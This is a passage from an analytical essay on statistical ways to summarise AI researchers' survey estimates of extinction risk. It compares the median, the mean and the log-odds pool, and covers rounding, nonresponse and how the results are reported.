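Among the high estimates, 50% is the most suspect. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that people who write 50 often mean "fifty-fifty" in the sense of "who knows?" rather than an even chance. These answers create a spike at 50, far above the numbers on either side. In *What Number Is “Fifty-Fifty”?* (2002), Bruine de Bruin and other colleagues noted that an explicit scale from 0 to 100 reduces the spike, and proposed ways to redistribute the excess 50s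 when a survey has already used an open-ended answer box.

ESPAI's respondents typed their answers, so they may be prone to this. The reconstruction has eight people at 50%. If all eight meant "no idea" and an analyst left them out, the summaries would change as follows.

| | Median | Mean | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 people | 5% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Without the eight at 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.6% |

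The mean falls by the most percentage points, but the log-odds pool falls by slightly more in proportion (22%, against 18% for the mean). An answer of 50% raises the pool because its log-odds of zero is far above an average of −3.

Leaving out all eight is surely too harsh, because some people think the chances are even. The number eight is also invented. An analyst could use the AI Impacts data file to compare how many answers are exactly 50 with how many are 40 or 60. A large excess at 50 would suggest that fifty-fifty answers inflate the mean, though people also favour 50 because it's a round number.

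In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari used a long-running survey of older Americans to study how people round the probabilities they report. They inferred how coarsely each person rounds from that person's answers to many questions. An answer of 50 might stand for anything from 25% to 75% if the person only ever writes 0, 50 or 100, but it stands for a much narrower range if they write 35 and 65 elsewhere.

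Their method would suit ESPAI. Half of the 2023 respondents gave probabilities that AI would reach milestones by fixed years, three for each of four tasks, so each of them gave at least a dozen numbers from which to infer their rounding habits.

Even without those data, we can work out how much rounding could matter in the reconstruction. Suppose that 5% can mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, that most larger answers can be off by five points, and that 50% can mean anything from 25% to 75%. If everyone rounded in the same direction, the true mean could be as low as 12% or as high as 20%, and the true median as low as 2.5% or as high as 7.5%. In practice, many of the errors would cancel in the mean, but they might not in the median, which depends on what the respondents near the middle meant by 5%.

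Because the answers cluster at 5% and 10%, the blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, puts the "real" median at more like 8%. A rough check is to treat the reconstruction's 5% answers as views spread evenly between 2.5% and 7.5%, which gives a median of about 6%. The same method gives about 8% for the loss-of-control question, where slightly more than half answered 10% or more. So thezvi's figure fits the loss-of-control question but is a little high for the general one.

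### Contradictions elsewhere in the questionnaire

Respondents may also not have believed their own numbers. thezvi points out that anyone who sees a 10% chance of human extinction should be extremely concerned about it. Yet when 1,345 respondents rated how much concern various AI scenarios deserve, the top worry was false information such as deepfakes, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

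This is less contradictory than it looks, because the concern question covers only the next thirty years, while the general question has no time limit. Grace and colleagues also note that researchers may be concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the answers don't show which. A researcher could consistently be more concerned for now about deepfakes, which already exist, and still give extinction a 10% chance in the long run.

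Other answers give mixed evidence. About 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, as one would expect from people who take the risk seriously. But of the 671 respondents asked about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% attributed those concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A respondent can hold that view and still put extinction at 5%, but it suggests that they are not closely engaged with the subject.

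A commenter under thezvi's post goes further and takes the inconsistencies as a sign that people answer according to which camp they feel they belong to. If so, one worried researcher might write 10% and an equally worried colleague 40%, and the gap between them, which affects both the mean and the log-odds pool, would mean nothing. The median has an advantage here because it depends mainly on the order of the answers, but the 5% it reports would still reflect a respondent's mood.

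The evidence doesn't support treating the answers as purely expressive. If they were, changing the details of the question shouldn't affect them, but the share of people answering 10% or more fell when the organisers added a hundred-year limit.

### Who answered, and who didn't

Critics often suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. The organisers tried to prevent this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have found out more.

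In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. Response rates were between 8% and 9% whichever logos she used. She says this was far from a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the message.

#### Differences between groups

For 2023, the organisers looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Grace and colleagues report how likely each group was to respond, relative to the overall response rate.

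| Group | Response rate relative to the overall rate | Known difference in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Work in industry | 61% | Median 5%, the same as academia |
| Women | 66% | Fewer extreme expectations, good or bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | Little difference |
| In Asia | 84% | Median 10% for those who studied in Asia, 5% for Europe and North America |

Women make up about a tenth of the researchers, so at 66% of the usual response rate they would be about 6.6% of the respondents. Even if their mean estimate were five points lower than the men's, raising their share to a tenth would lower the overall mean by less than 0.2 points. Correcting for Asia would make the results slightly more pessimistic.

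Industry is harder to judge because its response rate was the lowest and the only comparison is between medians, which could be similar even if the means differed widely.

#### People who left partway

The organisers can rule out one kind of bias almost completely. Grace's worst case, in which the people who dropped out or skipped the direct question were exactly the least worried, leaves the 2023 median at 5%. About 5% of respondents dropped out and about 5% of the rest skipped the question, so about 9.75% of the full group would be missing from the bottom of the list, and its true middle would be at

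(50 − 9.75) / 90.25 = 44.6%

of the way up the answers that remain.

The other summaries would fall if the missing people had all answered 0%. The general question's mean would be 14.6% instead of 16.2%. The reconstruction's log-odds pool would drop from 4.7% to 3.2%, even with 0% replaced by a value as high as 0.1%.

The same argument doesn't work for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. If the missing 27% were the least worried, the true median would be about a third of the way up the recorded answers, which is 1% in the reconstruction. Nothing suggests that the dropouts were unworried, but the 2022 data can't rule it out.

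Grace takes the low dropout rate in 2023 as a sign that few people declined the survey because they disliked the topic, since people who disliked it should also have quit on reaching the extinction questions. This argument is only moderately convincing, because respondents who reached those questions had already spent a quarter of an hour on the survey and were about to earn $50.

About 15% of the people who looked at the survey questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them would have given the worst category less than 5%, including their answers would bring the median on the five-outcome question just below 5%. But many probably left before the third page, and it would be surprising if they all held the same opinion.

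#### The 85% who never replied

Grace's bound works because very few people are missing. With 85% missing, the same method gives a range too wide to be useful. If all the non-respondents had answered 0%, the median would be 0% and the mean 2.4%. If they had all answered 100%, the median would be 100% and the mean 87%. No sound statistical method can narrow that range without an assumption about what the non-respondents think.

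Non-respondents would not have to differ much from respondents to change the headline medians. On the five-outcome question, 57.8% of respondents gave the worst category a probability of at least 5%. If only 48% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for both groups combined would be below 5%. On the general question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. If 51% of non-respondents would have done so, the combined median would be 10%.

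A 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind, but that doesn't make the respondents representative. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that predicts a rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited.

The best evidence against a large bias is that few respondents were enthusiasts. Only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and people who had thought little about them had the same median as everybody else. This evidence supports the median more than the mean. If that 10.3% averaged 30% on the general question, removing them would lower the mean from 16.2% to 14.6%, which is still about three times the median, so enthusiasts would explain little of the gap between the two.

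### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that subject experts have done poorly at forecasting in other fields. The spread of the answers is another reason to doubt them, because if some people say 1% and others 50%, most of them can't be close to the truth.

The tournament included people with a forecasting record. Grace and colleagues quote its medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, with a 95% interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median. ESPAI's hundred-year question had a median of 5%, but it also counted permanent disempowerment, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Nobody can have a track record on extinction, and the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years.

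Averaging many poor guesses sometimes gives a good estimate because individual errors cancel. Errors cancel less well near 0%, where people can guess much too high but only slightly too low. If 100 people all believe the probability is 1% but ten carelessly type 50, the median is still 1% and the log-odds pool is 1.6%, but the mean is 5.9%. Careless answers of this kind would widen the gap between the mean and the median without any real disagreement among researchers. An error that most respondents share, such as misjudging how hard AI is to control, would shift all three summaries, and surveying more researchers would not correct it.

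## Which summary represents the researchers

Even if every respondent answered carefully and meant exactly what they typed, the best summary would depend on what "represent" means. The median suits a journalist who wants to report a typical opinion. The mean is arguably the best fit for a government that needs a probability to calculate how much to spend on prevention. The log-odds pool is meant to help a forecaster combine what the respondents know into an estimate better than any one person's. Each summary depends on assumptions that this survey may not satisfy.

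### The median as a typical opinion

The argument for the median is that a typical opinion should have two properties that the median has and the mean lacks. About as many people should be above it as below it, and nobody should be able to move it towards their own view by exaggerating.

A vote would also favour the median. Suppose each of the 100 people in the reconstruction voted for whichever of two figures was closer to their own answer. The median of 5% would beat the mean of 16% by 68 votes to 32, 10% by 55 to 45, and 1% by 60 to 40. If they judged closeness in log-odds, 5% would still beat 16%, but only by 55 to 45.

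One objection to the median is that it stays the same whether the people in the upper half say 10% or 90%. In the reconstruction, 45 people answered 10% or more. The mean would be 5.5% if they had all answered 10% and 41.5% if they had all answered 90%, but the median would be 5% in both cases. It seems wrong to give both groups the same summary when nearly half of the second group expects a catastrophe.

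A defender of the median can reply that a typical opinion isn't supposed to describe the untypical ones. Publishing the upper quartile alongside the median removes the problem, because the upper quartile would be 10% in one group and 90% in the other. That is a good reply, but a defender who makes it accepts that the median isn't enough by itself.

A group may also have no typical opinion. Adamczewski found something like this in the forecasts of when machines will be able to do every occupation. For 2080 and 2100, the individual probabilities form one big cluster near 0 and another near 1. A median could describe only one cluster, and a small change in the clusters' sizes could move it to the other. This is less of a problem for the extinction answers, because many people answered 5%.

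### The mean as a probability to act on

Suppose that one of the 1,321 people who answered the general question has the right probability, that the other answers add nothing to it, and that each person is equally likely to be the one who is right. Your own probability should then be the mean of their answers.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives a simple example of the same reasoning. A claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true, which is the mean of the two. In the paper's simulations of cases like this, the claims were true about as often as the mean predicted.

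The mean also suits standard cost-benefit analysis, because an expected loss is proportional to its probability. If every respondent calculated the expected loss from their own answer, the average would equal the expected loss calculated from the mean answer. A measure that removes the whole risk at a cost of 10% of the damage is worth buying at a probability of 16.2% but not at 5%.

Averaging the probabilities only works if the quantity you care about is proportional to the probability. Suppose one engineer puts the yearly chance of a dam failing at 1% and another puts it at 10%. The first expects the dam to last 100 years and the second expects 10, for an average of 55. But a dam with the mean failure rate of 5.5% a year would last only about 18 years, so it would be better to average the lifetimes. The general question asks for one probability over all time, so this problem arises only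 if somebody converts the answers into yearly risks.

#### Trusting everyone equally

The case for the mean is weak where it assumes that all respondents deserve equal trust. Nobody has shown that they are equally likely to be right, and a minority with high answers accounts for most of the mean. Commenters debate this under *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay that defends the mean. One commenter imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person who puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying.

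Another commenter responds with an example that uses the same numbers. Ten people estimate the chance that they will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within the next year. Nine of them reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks in a database and finds the sequence in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. That person says 1 in 10, and theirs is the only estimate worth listening to, even though it is the outlier.

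The survey can't show whether a researcher who answers 50% is more like the lottery player or the person with the database. A reader who suspects they are like the lottery player can still use the mean but give high answers less weight. In the reconstruction, giving each of the 15 people who answered 50% or more a tenth of the normal weight lowers the mean from 16.1% to 8.4%, which is still well above the median.

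Readers may also have a prior, meaning a probability they held before seeing the survey. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, worked out when a linear pool follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. In one such case, a decision maker has specified in advance only the average answers they expect from the experts, and wants a formula that meets a certain consistency condition. The resulting pool includes the decision maker's prior. Someone who started at 1% and gave the survey's 16.2% half the weight would end up at 8.6%. Acting on 16.2% makes sense only for a reader who defers to the respondents completely.

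### The log-odds pool as combined evidence

The argument for the mean depends on the answers being rival claims, one of which is right, but the respondents might each hold a different piece of the evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that measures its strength, which adds the logarithm of that factor to the log-odds. Averaging log-odds can therefore be understood as averaging the experts' evidence, an interpretation given in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*.

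#### Pooling before or after new evidence

The best-known formal argument for this method concerns a panel of experts who could combine their opinions either before or after they learn the result of an experiment. Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, call a pool "externally Bayesian" if the order makes no difference. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that only logarithmic pools have this property, given some technical conditions and a panel that agrees on how strong the new evidence is. The log-odds pool is the equal-weight version for yes/no questions.

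For example, suppose two researchers put the probability of an extinction-level outcome at 1% and 20%. They then learn of a finding that both consider four times as likely if the outcome will happen as if it won't. Their odds quadruple, so their answers rise to 3.9% and 50%.

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Mean | 31.9% | 26.9% |

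The median passes this test too on a yes/no question with an odd number of answers, because multiplying everyone's odds by four leaves the same person in the middle. (Genest's theorem is about pooling whole distributions, so this doesn't contradict it.)

The five-point discrepancy in the mean arises only if both researchers are still trusted equally after one has predicted the finding better. The researcher at 20% thought the finding more likely in advance, and so deserves more trust once it arrives. Suppose the finding had a 40% chance of turning up if the outcome is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. The researcher at 20% then expected it with a probability of 16%, and the other with a probability of 10.3%. Weighting their updated answers in those proportions gives a mean of 31.9%, the same as pooling first.

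It is also a strong assumption that these researchers agree about the evidence. One could have seen the launch of ChatGPT as a sign that dangerous AI was closer, while another could have seen it as a sign that developers can make AI do what people want.

#### Merging outcomes

A different theorem favours the mean. In 1981 Kevin McConway showed, again under technical conditions, that weighted averages are the only pools that give the same result whether you merge outcomes before or after pooling. The log-odds pool does not. In the earlier example of two people who both gave the worst outcome 10%, the pooled figure was 15% when the analyst kept two good outcomes separate and 10% when the analyst merged them. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) credits logarithmic pooling with both properties, but the example shows that it lacks this one.

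Under the conditions of the two theorems, no formula that uses more than one person's answers can have both properties. The theorems don't settle much about the general question, because it has no outcomes to merge and the order of pooling and updating matters only to someone who plans to revise the pooled figure later. McConway's result is more relevant to the five-outcome question, where it is a good reason to prefer the mean.

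#### Missing information about the evidence

Tammet and colleagues list the situations in which a log-odds pool gives exactly the right probability. One is when both people have the same evidence. Another is when both exaggerate, reporting log-odds twice as large as their separate evidence justifies. But if two people have independent evidence and report it accurately, the correct formula multiplies their odds and corrects for the prior they started from, π:

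combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π) / π

Suppose two researchers with independent evidence each put the probability of an extinction-level outcome at 5%. If both started from 50%, each has found evidence against that outcome, and the combined probability is 0.3%. If both started from 1%, each has found evidence for it, and the combined probability is 21.5%. If they instead relied on the same paper, the combined probability is 5%.

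The survey had no questions about respondents' starting probabilities or evidence, so an analyst can't tell which of these results is right. The log-odds pool gives 5% in every case. Extremizing would lower it further, which is the wrong direction for people who started from 1%.

#### Extreme answers and better information

A defender of log-odds can argue that extreme answers deserve their influence because they tend to come from better-informed people. A commenter under *Average probabilities, not log odds* tested this in a simulation where all the experts followed the same information but each stopped at a random moment. Those who stopped later knew more and, on average, gave more extreme forecasts. Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings.

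The essay itself contains a counterexample. Two people forecast the exact sequence of the next 20 coin flips. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million, while the other gives one particular sequence 10%. The second person's number is much closer to 50%, but that person is the one claiming to have inside information.

How strong an argument an answer needs depends on where the respondent starts. If it first seems very unlikely that a technology could wipe out humanity, someone who answers 50% has moved further, and needs a stronger argument, than someone who answers 0.1%. Of the three summaries, the log-odds pool has the weakest claim to represent the researchers, because it depends on facts about their evidence that nobody collected.

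### What each summary minimises

You can also compare the summaries by how close each is to all the answers, but the result depends on how you measure distance. The median minimises the total absolute distance, where an answer 20 points away counts twice as much as one 10 points away. The mean minimises the total squared distance, where the farther answer counts four times as much.

The log-odds pool minimises total relative entropy, a measure of how poorly one probability stands in for another. For a pooled figure x and an individual answer p, it is

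x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))

If p is 0%, this is infinite for any x above zero, which is the problem of zeros in another form. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* notes that the mean also minimises relative entropy measured in the opposite direction, from the individual answers to the pool.

The table applies all three measures to the reconstruction, with 0.1% and 99.9% in place of 0% and 100% for the last column.

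| Summary | Average absolute distance (points) | Square root of average squared distance (points) | Average relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 5% | 14.6 | 25.8 | 0.249 |
| Mean, 16.1% | 17.3 | 23.3 | 0.341 |
| Log-odds pool, 4.7% | 14.7 | 26.0 | 0.249 |

Each summary is necessarily best in its own column, although rounding hides the log-odds pool's advantage over the median in the last column. The table therefore can't show which summary is best overall. It also measures closeness to the respondents' answers, not to the truth.

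Scoring rules can show how the choice of summary affects accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose two researchers estimate 5% and 50%, and you copy one at random. Your expected Brier score is 0.576 if the event happens and 0.126 if it doesn't. Using their mean of 27.5% instead lowers that score by 0.051 in both cases, and no other number guarantees a bigger improvement.

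Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability you gave to what happened. The log-odds pool, 18.7% in this example, gives the best guaranteed improvement under this score. Saying 0.01% when you should have said 1% adds a large penalty under the logarithmic score but almost none under the Brier score. Readers therefore have a reason to use the log-odds pool if they prefer the logarithmic score and the mean if they prefer the Brier score.

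### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested these methods in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, using forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions whose answers later became known. An extremized log-odds pool had the best Brier score. Without extremizing, the log-odds pool beat both the mean and the median.

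The ranking was the same on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Half of these questions had at least 78 forecasters.

| Brier score on Metaculus questions | Log-odds pool | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts weighted equally | 0.130 | 0.134 | 0.138 |
| Recent forecasts weighted more | 0.116 | 0.121 | 0.122 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than switching from the mean to the log-odds pool. In 1978, David Seaver ran an experiment with 11 groups of four people and 100 general-knowledge questions, and found little difference between the two methods. But the answers were between 5% and 95%, where the two methods usually give similar results.

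Newer tests don't produce a clear winner either. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) finds that the median generally did better than the mean when combining up to 30 human forecasts per question from several seasons of forecasting tournaments. In tests with forecasts by AI language models, the choice made almost no difference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports scores of 0.1140 for the mean of ten forecasts, 0.1142 for a trimmed mean and 0.1138 for the median. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), averaging log-odds didn't consistently beat averaging probabilities.

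When the log-odds pool is more accurate than the mean, part of the reason may be that it is typically closer to 0% or 100%, which gives it some of the benefit of extremizing. If so, it does better partly because those forecasters were too cautious, and the mean could be more accurate for an overconfident group.

#### Do the results apply to extinction?

There are several reasons to doubt that these tests apply to ESPAI. People in tournaments and on Metaculus choose to forecast, can revise their answers and find out how they did, whereas ESPAI's respondents will never receive scores for their extinction estimates. The 2026 tournament comparison also included only people who had at least five scored questions from the previous season and had written reasons for their forecasts in the current one.

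The tests also avoid the problem of zeros. The Metaculus forecasts ran from 1% to 99%, so the log-odds pool always had a value. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which compares pooling rules for AI forecasts, returns 50% whenever a set of forecasts includes both 0% and 100%. Tammet and colleagues note that this is a convention, not a result of the pooling rule. It may be harmless with two or three forecasts, but in the reconstruction it would give 50% for a group in which more than half of the people answered 5% or less.

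The biggest obstacle is that the more accurate summary depends on how often the events happen. Across many questions with answers like those in the reconstruction, the log-odds pool of 4.7% would get a better Brier score than the mean of 16.1% if fewer than about 10.4% of the events happened, and a worse one if more did. So we would already need to know roughly how likely extinction is to tell which summary is more accurate for it. The general question also has no deadline, so it can never resolve to "no".

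ESPAI's own data allow a partial test. Some respondents to the 2016 survey gave probabilities that AI would reach various milestones within ten years, and those forecasts came due in 2026. Scoring the mean, median and log-odds pool of these answers would test the methods on AI researchers. It wouldn't show whether researchers who are good at predicting milestones such as laundry folding are also good at predicting extinction.

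### The organisers' different habits for timing and risk

The organisers of ESPAI use different summaries for different questions. For the timing questions, Grace and colleagues use a mean, which gives their well-known forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. When they discuss extinction in the text, they lead with medians of 5% or 10%. Grace's account of the 2022 results also starts with the median respondent and gives the averages further down.

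The mean is also higher than the median on many of the timing questions. The table shows Adamczewski's figures for respondents who gave the probability of a milestone within a fixed number of years, and includes the general question for comparison.

| Question, 2023 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
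| All occupations automatable within 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| All occupations automatable within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| Extinction-level outcome, general question | 16.2% | 5% |

The organisers summarise timing and risk differently. Their headline figure for the general question would be 16% if they used the timing method for risk, and HLMI within ten years would look much less likely if they used the risk method for timing. Putting "50% by 2047" next to "5% chance of extinction" combines the two methods, which makes AI look closer without making it look as dangerous as the timing method would.

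The difference has some justification. The timing forecasts need a whole curve, and the mean of many curves is easy to interpret as the group's combined probability for each year. The extinction result is a single number that people mostly read as a description of opinion. Grace and colleagues publish both the mean and the median for extinction, but they don't explain why they treat the two subjects differently.

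Adamczewski prefers the median for timing as well. You can combine people's curves by averaging their probabilities for a given year or their years for a given probability. The two methods give the same result with medians but can give very different results with means, because a few people give dates in the very distant future. He compared the mean and the median for HLMI, full automation and four individual occupations. Each time, the median curve started below the mean and later overtook it, so the date looks more certain under the median.

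He has only "very low" confidence, though, that using the median instead of the mean is an improvement, and he calls the mean a reasonable option, even though he rates the choice as having a high impact on the numbers. He is far more confident about showing how widely the answers vary.

### Reporting the spread

For timing estimates, Adamczewski recommends publishing the range of the middle half of answers along with the median. In his analysis, the median researcher gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and the middle half of researchers range from 1% to 60%, so few readers would think the experts agree.

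The same format would work for extinction. For the general question in 2023, it would report a median of 5%, with the middle half of responses between about 1% and 20%. The quartiles also help explain the mean, because they show that a quarter of respondents gave about 20% or more.

One drawback of reporting several numbers is that people rarely repeat them all. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or for full automation. Six of the seven gave only the HLMI date, although the organisers had published both with equal prominence. He concludes that hoping readers will pass on two results when one will do is largely futile. Several news reports about extinction likewise gave the 5% without the 16%.

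It is best to give the spread in one quotable sentence. For a news story, "Half of the researchers put the risk at 5% or more, and a quarter put it at about 20% or more" would do. A cost-benefit analysis should use the mean, state that the mean gives all respondents equal weight, and repeat the calculation with less weight on the highest answers. A log-odds pool belongs in a technical appendix, with the number of zero answers and the results for several values substituted for them.
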